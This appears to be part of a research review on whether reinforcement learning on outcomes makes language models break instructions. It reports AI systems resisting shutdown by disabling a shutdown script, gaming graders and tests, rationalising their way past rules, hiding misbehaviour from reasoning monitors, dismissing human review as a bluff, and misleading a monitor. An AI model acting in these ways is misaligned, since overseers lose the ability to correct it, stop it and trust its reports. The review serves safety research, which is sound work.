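Comparisons differ in how much of $c$ they hold fixed. From weakest to strongest:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different labs | The test | Everything about the training |
| Generations within one lab | Much of the staff and method | Base model, safety data, tasks, tools |
| A base model's chat and reasoning versions | Pretraining | All later training stages |
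| Checkpoints of one RL run | Everything before the run | Task mix during the run, if the lab changed it |
| Copies of one model given assigned training | Everything except the assigned training | Chance, which repeated runs can measure |

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides examples of the middle rows. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks with shortcuts available, such as reading the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result. The system prompt did not forbid the shortcuts, so the benchmark measures reward hacking rather than noncompliance, but the two behaviours are similar enough for the comparison to be useful.

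OpenAI's reasoning models took shortcuts more often than GPT-4o, a conventional model. GPT-4o took one in 0.9% of cases, o1 in 6.8%, o3-mini in 7.1%, o4-mini in 8.4% and o3 in 11.8%. Only between o1 and o3 does a change in behaviour coincide with a published change in the amount of reinforcement learning, which apparently increased tenfold. But OpenAI also taught o3 to use tools and rebuilt its safety data, and the new tool training would matter most on a tool-use benchmark like this one.

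Thaman sees the same pattern at Anthropic, with 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This interpretation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied more on RL, but Thaman gives no RL compute for either model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also newer, so the difference could just as well come from Anthropic training the behavior out of its models.

The strongest contrast in the benchmark is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share a pretrained base. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Chance and pretraining are unlikely to explain it. But R1-Zero had more RL than V3 and, unlike V3, no supervised fine-tuning on good responses, which helps teach a model how to behave. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. Adding DeepSeek-R1, which had both kinds of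 training, would have shown whether the gap persists after instruction and safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports IF-Eval scores of 83.3 for R1 and 86.1 for V3, so R1 followed simple instructions almost as well as V3.

Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids most of these problems, because only the amount of RL increases from one to the next. DeepSeek's results before and after its first RL stage come close to this. For OpenAI's o3, a better-known case, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late checkpoints from capabilities-focused RL without safety training. But each series of checkpoints comes from one run on one set of tasks, so it can't show what the same amount of RL on other tasks would have done.

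In the strongest design, researchers give identical copies of one model different training, so any later difference between the copies must come from the training or from chance. Fu and colleagues did this with four Qwen models and found that instruction-following fell slightly after outcome-based RL. But these experiments are usually small. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and researchers outside the big labs can rarely afford RL runs like those behind frontier models.

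### Old and new models on ODCV-Bench

The most systematic comparison of model generations is in the ODCV-Bench paper. For nine model families, Li, Fung and colleagues ran a 2025 predecessor of the current model on the same 40 workplace scenarios and had the same four judges score the runs. The table shows the share of misaligned runs, with a 95% interval for each change between generations.

| Family | Old | New | Change in points |
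|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
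| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Four families got worse and five got better. This is as even a split as nine families allow, so a sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 1. If there were no trend, and each family were equally likely to get worse or better, at least four of the nine would get worse 75% of the time (382 of 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes). Accounting for the size of the changes makes little difference, since the average change is +1.3 points and the median is −1.3.

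So the data don't show that newer models generally break more constraints. This is evidence against the strong hypothesis that each generation gets more RL and becomes less compliant whatever else its developer does. For several reasons, it doesn't refute the weaker claim that RL pushes models in that direction.

With nine families, the test had little chance of detecting a trend. At least eight would have to change in the same direction for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if each new generation had a 70% chance of being worse than the last, the test would detect this only about one time in five.

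A model's version number also doesn't measure how much RL it had. Li, Fung and colleagues do not report how much the amount of RL differed between the old and new models, and they state that the benchmark can't support causal claims about training. Both Grok models in the test came after the tenfold increase in RL that xAI announced between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Where RL did increase between the tested versions, better safety training may have cancelled its effect, as in the invented example of Lab X.

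The sign test also gives every change equal weight, although some are much better established than others. Of the changes in the rate, only the increases for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero. The average severity of violations fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, with GLM's falling from 1.96 to 0.92 on the five-point scale. Some families probably got worse while others got better. Asking what the developers of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 changed is more promising than asking whether models in general are getting worse, but outsiders don't have the training records to find out.

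### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the cause directly by experimenting on copies of one base model, varying whether instructions conflict with reward during RL, whether the copy has had safety training, and how much RL it gets.

Suppose a training task is to repair a program, and the prompt tells the model not to edit a configuration file. In the conflict version, editing the file is the easiest way to make the tests pass, and the grader checks only the tests. In the version without conflict, the prompt is the same but the file has nothing to do with the bug, so obeying doesn't make the task harder. The researchers would adjust the difficulty so that the copies trained on each version succeed about equally often and gain similar ability. Then they would test every copy on instructions that never appeared in training, including one to allow a shutdown.

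The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | RL with conflict | RL without conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding results teaches overriding | Noncompliance rises with dose | Stays flat |
| Greater ability | Rises with dose | Rises about as much |
| Safety training alone | Flat, but lower with safety training | Flat, but lower with safety training |

A mixture of causes is likely. For example, noncompliance might rise with conflict only in the copies without safety training, in which case both RL and safety training would be part of the cause. The timing could matter too, since safety training might prevent a habit from forming if it comes before the RL but have to undo the habit if it comes after. The test would also need about 460 runs per model, not 100, to have an 80% chance of telling a 7% rate of disobedience, like o3's in Palisade's test, from a 3% rate.

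Two studies have carried out parts of this design. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of different sizes with the same RL, rewarding them for pleasing simulated users. In a therapy setting, larger models were less likely to encourage vulnerable users' harmful behaviour. The researchers then repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter base models without safety training, which learned to encourage such behaviour about as readily as the smallest chat models. Chat models of the same size as the base models showed little of this tendency.

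This suggests that the protection comes from safety training rather than model size, although chat models also differ from base models in other ways. The researchers ran the base-model comparison only for therapy, and larger chat models behaved worse in the other two settings, so the ideal experiment would need more than one kind of task. They also based the reward on a language model's guess at user satisfaction instead of a checkable result, and they gave the models no explicit instruction to break.

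In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b with RL on coding tasks it could pass by cheating. Before the RL, they trained some copies to follow written rules, including never to game an evaluation. On coding problems whose tests contradict the task, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after the RL. The copies trained on the rules also learned to cheat, and rewarding them for following the rules during the same RL did not reduce the cheating. The study deliberately set the reward against the rule, so it is strong evidence that RL can override a trained rule. It is weaker evidence about o3, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often such conflicts arose in o3's training. gpt-oss-20b was also already a reasoning model, so the experiment did not start from a model with no outcome-based RL.

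The full experiment would not be especially expensive for a large lab. The different doses could come from checkpoints of the same runs, so only the four combinations of conflict and safety training would need separate runs. Three repeats of each would make 12 runs, which would cost about $2.4 million at DeepSeek's price of about $202,000 for R1-Zero. Training in live computer environments would cost more because the tests run slowly and someone would have to write the tasks. Even several times that sum would be a small fraction of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

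## How could rewarding results teach a model to override instructions?

The experiment described above depends on the difference between instructions that get in the way of a reward and instructions that don't. To see why this matters, suppose the prompt for the same broken program forbids editing a configuration file, but the grader only runs the tests. The model passes in 30% of attempts when it leaves the file alone and in 80% when it edits the file, and a pass earns a reward of 1 either way. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to show which way training pushes the model and how strongly.

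### The incentive in a single choice

Let $p$ be the probability that the model edits the file. The network sets this probability through a score called a logit, $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so a higher logit means a higher probability. The expected reward is

$$J = 0.8\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)$$

Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$. Because $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, the gradient is

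$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.8-0.3)$$

If the model edits the file in 5% of attempts, the gradient is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.024. Because it is positive, each update makes editing slightly more likely. The grader doesn't reward rule-breaking itself, but attempts that break the rule pass more often. They make up 5% of all attempts but about 12% of the successful ones, which training reinforces.

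The gradient is small at first and grows as the behaviour becomes more common. With a step size of 1, the model needs about 50 updates to go from editing the file 5% of the time to 50%, or about 2,000 if it starts at 0.1%. If the model never edits the file, $p$ and the gradient are both zero, so training can't teach the behaviour.

Outcome-based RL therefore amplifies things the model already does occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small study, illustrates this with 29 school-level maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL, when it always picked its most likely next token, and right afterwards. When the original model tried each problem 64 times with some randomness, it solved all 29 at least once. It could already reach these answers, and RL made it reach them reliably. Rule-breaking could start the same way, since pretraining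 text contains many examples of people getting round restrictions.

Training can also reinforce rule-breaking that is rare at first. In groups of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, a model that breaks the rule 5% of the time will break it at least once in 56% of groups. At 0.1%, the figure is 1.6% of groups, which is still thousands of groups over hundreds of thousands of questions.

A real model chooses thousands of tokens in each attempt and has no single logit for editing a file. DeepSeek's algorithm also rescales rewards within each group, which changes the size of the update. The calculation therefore indicates which way training pushes a model and what affects that pressure, but it can't predict how fast a particular model would change.

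### What a penalty has to do

Developers could add a check for rule-breaking. If the check catches a violation with probability $d$ and subtracts a penalty $k$, editing the file earns an average reward of $0.8 - dk$. The incentive disappears when $dk = 0.5$, so a check that catches half of all violations needs a penalty of 1, as large as the reward for success, and a check that catches a tenth needs a penalty of 5. If the grader instead gives caught attempts a score of zero, it has to catch 62.5% of violations to remove the incentive.

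The table gives the gradient at $p = 0.05$ in several situations.

| Situation | Expected reward for obeying | Expected reward for breaking | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the easy route, no check | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.024 |
| Check catches 10%, penalty of 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.019 |
| Check catches 50%, penalty of 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rule has nothing to do with the task | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
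| Breaking the rule wastes effort | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.002 |

A penalty that works on one task can fail on a harder one. If obedient attempts succeed only 5% of the time, breaking the instruction earns 0.75 more reward on average than obeying it, and a penalty of 1 with half of violations caught still leaves an incentive of 0.25 to break it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Alignment by Socialization* with a model of evolutionary selection. Copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and only the copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. An environment that rewards only task completion favours agents that always pursue the task. Giving the agent a second objective with a fixed weight doesn't solve the problem, because a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even where people never reward breaking it.

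Their model differs from language model training because all copies share the same outcome and a wrong choice eliminates a copy. Brennan and colleagues tested related ideas only on small neural networks and don't claim that deployed language models work this way. But the point about fixed weights also applies to any reward that adds a bonus for success to a limited penalty for misconduct.

A penalty also affects only violations that the check catches. If the model can edit the file in a way the check misses, it still has the full incentive of 0.5 to do so. Brennan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it.

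### Training with and without conflicts

If following a rule doesn't affect success, the gradient on rule-following stays at zero however much RL the model goes through. This is the main weakness of the simplest version of Palisade's hypothesis, because maths problems with checkable answers usually contain no rule to break.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an older study of rewards based on human judgment, suggests that much of the harm comes from the mismatch between the reward and the real goal. It found that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators of wrong answers. Training with an accurate reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test, had fewer side effects because misleading evaluators no longer earned a reward. The explanations that came with the answers remained unconvincing,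 and evaluators often said they were unsure, because the accurate reward covered only the answer.

Ordinary maths training could still contain mild conflicts. Fu and colleagues found that most of their 23 reasoning models solved fewer problems when the prompt included side instructions about length or format. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.3%, and that of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 52.9% to 31.7%. One of the larger models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, did slightly better with the instructions. If a developer trained on prompts like these and scored only the answer, a model might earn more reward by ignoring the side instructions. The results don't establish this, because having extra instructions to think about may lower a model's accuracy whether or not it follows them.

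The share of training tasks that contain a conflict also matters. Suppose the model is equally inclined to break rules on every task, and that breaking a rule on an ordinary task lowers the chance of success by one percentage point because it wastes effort. Training then favours rule-breaking overall only if conflicts like the one in the example make up more than about 2% of tasks. Below that share, training makes the model slightly more obedient. This assumes the model can't tell the two kinds of task apart. If it can, it may learn to break rules only where doing so raises its chance of success.

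If outcome-based RL caused o3's behaviour, either its training included tasks in which breaking an instruction was rewarded, or the model carried over something it had learned on tasks without such conflicts. Palisade's statement to Live Science that developers may reward models for "circumventing obstacles" is consistent with both explanations. A coding agent regularly meets obstacles that nobody has forbidden it to work around, such as a missing package or a broken tool, and a grader rightly rewards it for getting past them. The model would later override an instruction if it treated a shutdown script as the same kind of obstacle.

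The two possibilities call for different remedies. If there were conflicts, developers could remove them or make the grader check the rule. If the behaviour is a generalisation, the problem would remain even if every training task were flawless. The small effects of RL on instruction-following in DeepSeek's model and in Fu and colleagues' Qwen models give little support to generalisation. But those runs contained few of the obstacles an agent meets on a computer, so they were unlikely to teach the habit Palisade has in mind.

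### What the model may have learned

People who blame outcome-based RL disagree about what it leaves behind in the model. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, considers which patterns of thought would lead to actions that training reinforces. A collection of narrow habits would qualify, and so would a general aim of getting a high score. During training, both would exploit a faulty test whenever one appeared. They would lead to different behaviour on a task unlike anything in training, where a habit has no familiar cue but a general aim can still guide the model.

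In Palisade's own explanation, the model has learned to keep going when something blocks it, and a shutdown notice looks enough like such a block to trigger this habit. The post calls a collection of habits like this a "kludge". A kludge would be unlikely to produce a competent new strategy, because training fitted each part to a particular kind of situation.

A commenter on Palisade's results proposed a second version, in which reasoning models behave as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader scoring the episode when it ends. The model works out what the grader would reward and often does that even when it conflicts with its instructions. In Palisade's test, the maths problems look like the scored task and the line about shutdown looks like background. If this is right, the model should allow a shutdown when the prompt makes clear that doing so earns the points. The commenter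 tested this by rewording Palisade's prompts.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, treats this kind of motive as one member of a larger family. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines fitness-seekers as AIs that aim at whatever makes training keep their behaviour, or at something close to it, and describes three main types:

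- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current training episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for the single action it is taking, where the return is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less.
- A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the model that the developer ends up using, even if that means giving up reward now.

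Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action then has the same return as the whole episode, so the first two types behave identically, but the third can behave very differently. Redwood suggests telling them apart with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its own reward to the maximum, since it doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. A deployment-influence seeker should decline, because accepting would give the developers a reason to replace it.

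In honest tests, the model may not believe the offer. Redwood also warns against training a model to behave well in these tests, because this could teach it to distrust them or could favour models that hide their aims better. These types of motive are idealised, and Redwood expects real motives to be mixed. Redwood's later post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

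The last version of the explanation is instrumental reasoning, which means choosing an action because it serves some other aim, and it doesn't depend on a grader. An argument in AI safety that predates language models holds that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. A model that has worked out that a shutdown will stop it at the third maths problem may disable the shutdown script just to reach the fifth. Outcome-based RL could contribute by making the model pursue tasks more single-mindedly, or just by making it better at planning. If better planning is the cause, a model that became equally capable in some other way should behave similarly.

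### How the versions differ in new settings

The versions predict different results for variations on Palisade's test. The predictions in the table follow from the descriptions above. Nobody has run all of these variations on one model.

| What the model has learned | The prompt says a shutdown earns full marks | Strong evidence that nobody is scoring the run | The task is already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
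| Habit of pushing past obstacles | Little change | Little change | May still interfere out of habit |
| Acting for an imagined grader | Allows shutdown | Interferes less, unless it always assumes a grader | Allows shutdown |
| Seeking influence in deployment | Allows shutdown if that helps it stay in use | Depends on its other motives | Allows shutdown |
| Reasoning from the task | Allows shutdown if it takes this as its new task | Little change | Allows shutdown |

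The prompt about full marks is only partly informative, because a model that then allows a shutdown may be responding to the scoring or may have understood that its task has changed. Only the explanation that the model has learned a habit of persisting clearly predicts that the new wording won't make it allow a shutdown.

Removing any sign of scoring is a better way to tell an imagined grader from reasoning about the task, but a model might assume a grader even then. Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers that act as though they are in training whatever the evidence from those that weigh how likely it is. Training could favour the first kind, because a model that stops trying to score well whenever it mistakes training for deployment will score lower. Redwood notes that this pressure may be weak if training rarely gives the model much reason to think it has been deployed. Tests would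 be a good guide to how the first kind behaves in deployment, because it assumes a grader in both settings. The second kind could act on other motives, better or worse, when the evidence of deployment is convincing.

On ODCV-Bench, models misbehaved far more often when preparing a journal submission than when preparing a nearly identical grant renewal. A single, coherent drive to finish tasks or please a grader should have produced more similar rates, so the gap is some evidence for a patchwork of habits, at least in those models. o3's results also count against a very strong drive. Telling it to allow itself to be shut down removed most of its interference, even though obeying meant leaving the maths problems unfinished.

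### When a later rule opposes a trained preference

The versions so far concern what a model does. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) also examined how a model reasons when its training conflicts with its instructions. Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests, and another copy of the same model scored how fully each answer complied, from 1 to 10. The other four settings used everyday choices. Two involved choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and two involved choosing between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later. For each type of choice, they trained one copy of the model to recommend one option and a second copy to recommend the other, scoring the rewarded option 1 and anything else 0.

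For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning, and the researchers kept the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones. They then trained the model to favour the best and avoid the worst, and repeated the process ten times. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, though it included a small penalty for putting the reasoning in the wrong format.

Afterwards, they tested the model on new questions with a list of principles in the system prompt, which they called a constitution. The principles always prescribed the opposite of what training had rewarded. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs received principles favouring long-term benefit. In all five settings, the models followed the principles less and less as training went on.

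The models' reasoning increasingly reinterpreted the principles to fit the answer that training had rewarded, which Howe and Carroll call motivated reasoning. The models seldom rejected the principles openly. One model that had to favour long-term benefit chose the immediate payoff, arguing that it might not need the money in a year. Another decided to write a racist essay, arguing that it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently scored 50 cases, matching Gemini's score exactly in 27 and coming within one point in 46.

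The justifications also misled a small model acting as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly judged from the answer alone that the model had broken its principles, then changed its verdict after reading the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

This experiment supports one part of the generalisation explanation. In the four settings with everyday choices, the training prompts contained no principle for the model to break, so training never rewarded disobedience itself. The model disobeyed later because the new instruction was to do the opposite of what it had learned. Similarly, an instruction to stop might conflict with a learned tendency to finish tasks.

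But the researchers chose rewards that clashed with the principles as directly as possible, whereas maths RL rewards correct answers, which hardly any operator instruction opposes. A rule against touching a file hinders only some tasks, and an instruction to allow a shutdown matters only if the notice arrives before the work is done. The main test's prompt also encouraged rationalisation by asking the model to name the answer it thought correct before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the model simply to follow the principles strictly, it complied more often on average, though compliance still declined in most settings. They ran each experiment once and report no error bars.

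Khursheed and colleagues found similar reasoning when the rules came from earlier training instead of the prompt. In an experiment separate from their coding tasks, they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. The share of seriously harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Copies first trained to follow written rules, including one against serious harm, had reached 60% by then and caught up with the original model by step 120.

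In 92% of the harmful answers from the copies trained on rules, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is only a small weapon. After the same RL, the figure for the original model was 34%. Since the copies and the original ended up about equally harmful, the model doesn't seem to need the justification to break the rule. More likely, the copies had learned the rules well enough to mention them in their reasoning, and RL then rewarded whatever reasoning got around the rules. GPT-6 Astra sometimes explained away its limits in a similar way in the UK institute's tests, though that doesn't show that its training rewarded such attacks.

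Neither study used a mix of tasks close to what a large developer would use. Every coding task in the study by Khursheed and colleagues allowed cheating, and half of each batch in their other experiment used the maths rewriting. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading lab would train only on data that conflicts with its own rules, and ask what would happen if 5% of the data did. In the simple calculation with one tendency and no penalty, a 5% share of conflicts would make the push towards breaking the rule a twentieth as strong. The model would need about 1,000 updates instead of 50 to go from breaking the rule 5% of the time to 50%. It would still reach 50% unless training on the other 95% of tasks counteracted that push.

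## What changes in one model as the training proceeds?

Howe and Carroll, and Khursheed and colleagues, deliberately created a conflict between a reward and a rule. Two 2026 studies by OpenAI and Apollo Research instead follow one of OpenAI's own training runs, with whatever mix of tasks it contained. Both use checkpoints from the capabilities-focused RL that went into o3, which targeted task performance and came before any safety training.

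The checkpoints share a developer and a base model and differ mainly in how much RL they have had, so they are the strongest public evidence on how the amount of RL affects a model.

The design still has limits. The studies order the checkpoints from early to late, so they show the direction of a change but not how much change a given amount of compute produces. Even the earliest checkpoint had been through some of the RL, so there is no checkpoint from before it to compare against. The model also became more capable during the run. The studies measured what the model wrote about grading, what it did when a grading hint contradicted an instruction, and how far its behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader, but neither measured noncompliance in general.

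### Reasoning about tests and graders

In March 2026 OpenAI used the tabletop-gaming term "metagaming" to describe a model's reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. For example, a model fixing a bug is metagaming if it starts to work out which hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Evaluation awareness is the narrower case in which the model writes that it is probably being tested on its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

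Over the part of o3's RL that the researchers studied, the share of alignment-test samples containing such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. The RL included no alignment tests, so the model did not learn to make these remarks by training on them. Metagaming in the wider sense, as detected by a model that read the chains of thought, rose on both kinds of test.

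The model seems to have become more inclined to bring up the possibility of a test without becoming much better at recognising one. When the researchers asked it whether given transcripts came from tests or from real use, its answers did not improve significantly over the same period.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole rise either. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has to record values above a permitted limit and can avoid a penalty by faking them. Metagaming rose steadily in this test, while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed about the same.

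The model's reasoning also depended on its incentives. In one version of a test, the prompt stated that this was an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would stop the model from being deployed, so the model had a reason to underperform. In a second version, a score below the threshold would stop deployment. The model's remarks about being evaluated increased significantly over training only in the first version. If RL had simply taught the model to make such remarks on every test, they would have increased in both versions.

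The model's actions changed less than its reasoning. In the power-seeking survey, the model privately answers questions that will determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse it those powers if the answers look too power-seeking. The misaligned action is to change the answers in the copy. Later checkpoints considered more possibilities about who might be checking and what would earn reward, but the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it had started.

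This is only moderate evidence against the idea that more RL steadily makes a model more deceptive, because the rate was high from the beginning and had limited room to rise. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions increased or stayed similarly high.

Two other findings bear on the idea that o3 learned to disobey by learning to cheat. The successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed remained very rare across the training environments during this part of the run. The researchers also found no sign of the villainous persona associated with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour can lead to broad bad behaviour. Reasoning about graders therefore grew while cheating seldom succeeded, unless much of the cheating went unnoticed. This reasoning could grow without cheating because knowing what a grader checks also helps with honest work, such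 as working out which edge cases a program must handle.

Counts based on the model's written reasoning can be wrong because they depend on recognising what the model means. Over training, the model increasingly used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the task, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual review. In five of the alignment tests, it also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose label for anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. The counts would also miss any case where a model acts on a guess about the grader without writing it down.

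The detailed measurements come from o3's training run, but OpenAI reports that metagaming grew in the same way in more recent RL runs. The researchers also saw reasoning about reward increase when they gave further capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, though they did not study this in depth.

### A number and a stray grading field

Most alignment tests put the model in an elaborate story, so it is hard to tell whether the model disbelieves the story, misreads it or doesn't care. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, from the same project, describes a much simpler test. The user gives an instruction about what number to output, and a stray field in the prompt hints that breaking the instruction with an odd number would earn reward. The researchers counted how often the model followed the hint.

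The late checkpoint followed the instruction more often than the early one, across many rewordings. The released o3, which had been through safety training, also followed it less often than the late checkpoint.

The researchers renamed the hint's field to test whether the model followed the hint only because it stood out in a short prompt. The model did not follow the hint when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but over training it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". This suggests that it was responding to the label's meaning. When the researchers encoded the hint in an obscure programming language that is extremely hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

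In the variants most relevant to noncompliance, the researchers removed the ambiguity by adding statements that following the hint would be misaligned, then increasingly emphatic and specific instructions not to follow it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint in some runs, including some where the prompt stated that nearly all responses would be checked for compliance or that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of those runs, the model convinced itself that the threat was a bluff, writing that "there is no actual human review."

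These variants come close to testing Palisade's claim directly. The instruction was clear and easy to follow, as it was in the shutdown test, and the tendency to override it grew with more RL. The scenario is artificial, though, because ordinary prompts rarely contain a field announcing a reward for doing the opposite. The test shows what the model does when such a field is present, but not how often it would act as if the field were there when it isn't.

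### Teaching the model what the grader wants

The model may also suspect that a hint in the prompt is a trick. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of this kind can't reliably measure reward-seeking, which they define as basing behaviour on what the model believes a grader rewards. A model that recognises the test may follow the user because it expects the real grader to reward that. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and submits code in the user's preferred style.

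In the paper's prompt-based tests, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy a grader in 39% to 42%. The checkpoints differ by at most three points on either measure, so these tests show almost no trend.

The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned instead of what the prompt said. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true. Their contrastive version works as follows:

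1. Choose two parties that might have a say over the model's code, such as the grader and the user, and a style choice with two exclusive options. One such choice is whether to build a list in Python with a compact "comprehension" or with an explicit for-loop.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents for each party, giving the two parties opposite preferences. The documents describe what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't simply imitate them.
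3. Train one copy of the checkpoint on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the user prefers loops, and a second copy on the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, such as comprehensions. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and the subscripts give the preference the documents assign to each. The gap is zero if both copies use comprehensions equally often. It is 100 points if the first copy always uses them and the second never does, which means the model follows the grader completely. A negative gap means the model follows the other party.

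The method needs two opposed parties because a simpler version failed. In early trials the researchers gave each model the preference of only one party, and the size of the shift was about the same whichever party they chose. The models' reasoning showed that this happened because they inferred one party's preference from the other's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. When the documents give the two parties opposite preferences, the model cannot please both.

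The paper mostly reports the gap in log-odds, applying $\ln(R/(1-R))$ to each rate before subtracting. Raw percentages understate changes near 0% and 100%. A move from 98% to 99.5% looks tiny beside one from 50% to 80%, but both roughly quadruple the odds, so they are about equal in log-odds.

### The trend over o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from across o3's capabilities-focused RL. They used four parties: OpenAI's grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European regulation, which served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model. The four parties form six pairs, each with three style choices and two directions per choice, so the researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. They then measured the style of each copy's code on 14 coding evaluations.

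Averaged over these evaluations, the model favoured the grader over each of the three other parties by a wider margin at the late checkpoint than at the early one. In pairs without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. RL had not made the model more responsive to authority in general, since the model did not come to strongly favour OpenAI's leadership over users, for example.

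The growth was large and almost continuous on short Python problems and on a task called Broken Promises Coding. It was smaller on programming exercises in a realistic agent environment and on coding tasks mixed with a moral dilemma, where the evidence for some pairs was unclear or slightly negative. The researchers do not know why the growth differed. They suggest that models may recall the documents less readily in some settings, or may seek reward less there.

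Later checkpoints may also show this change because they absorb the documents better. The flat results for pairs without the grader only partly rule this out, because a model that had leaned towards the grader all along, but at first learned the documents poorly, would also show growth only in the pairs that include the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* separately examines this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recall the documents, and concludes that neither adequately accounts for the change.

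The style results have a more basic limit as evidence about obedience. The coding requests didn't ask for single quotes or for-loops, so a model that adopted the grader's style broke no instruction. It was choosing between two background preferences, one of which rested on the odd premise that OpenAI's leadership has strict views on quotation marks. To connect the trend with noncompliance, the researchers needed to test a more consequential choice.

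### Keeping a promise

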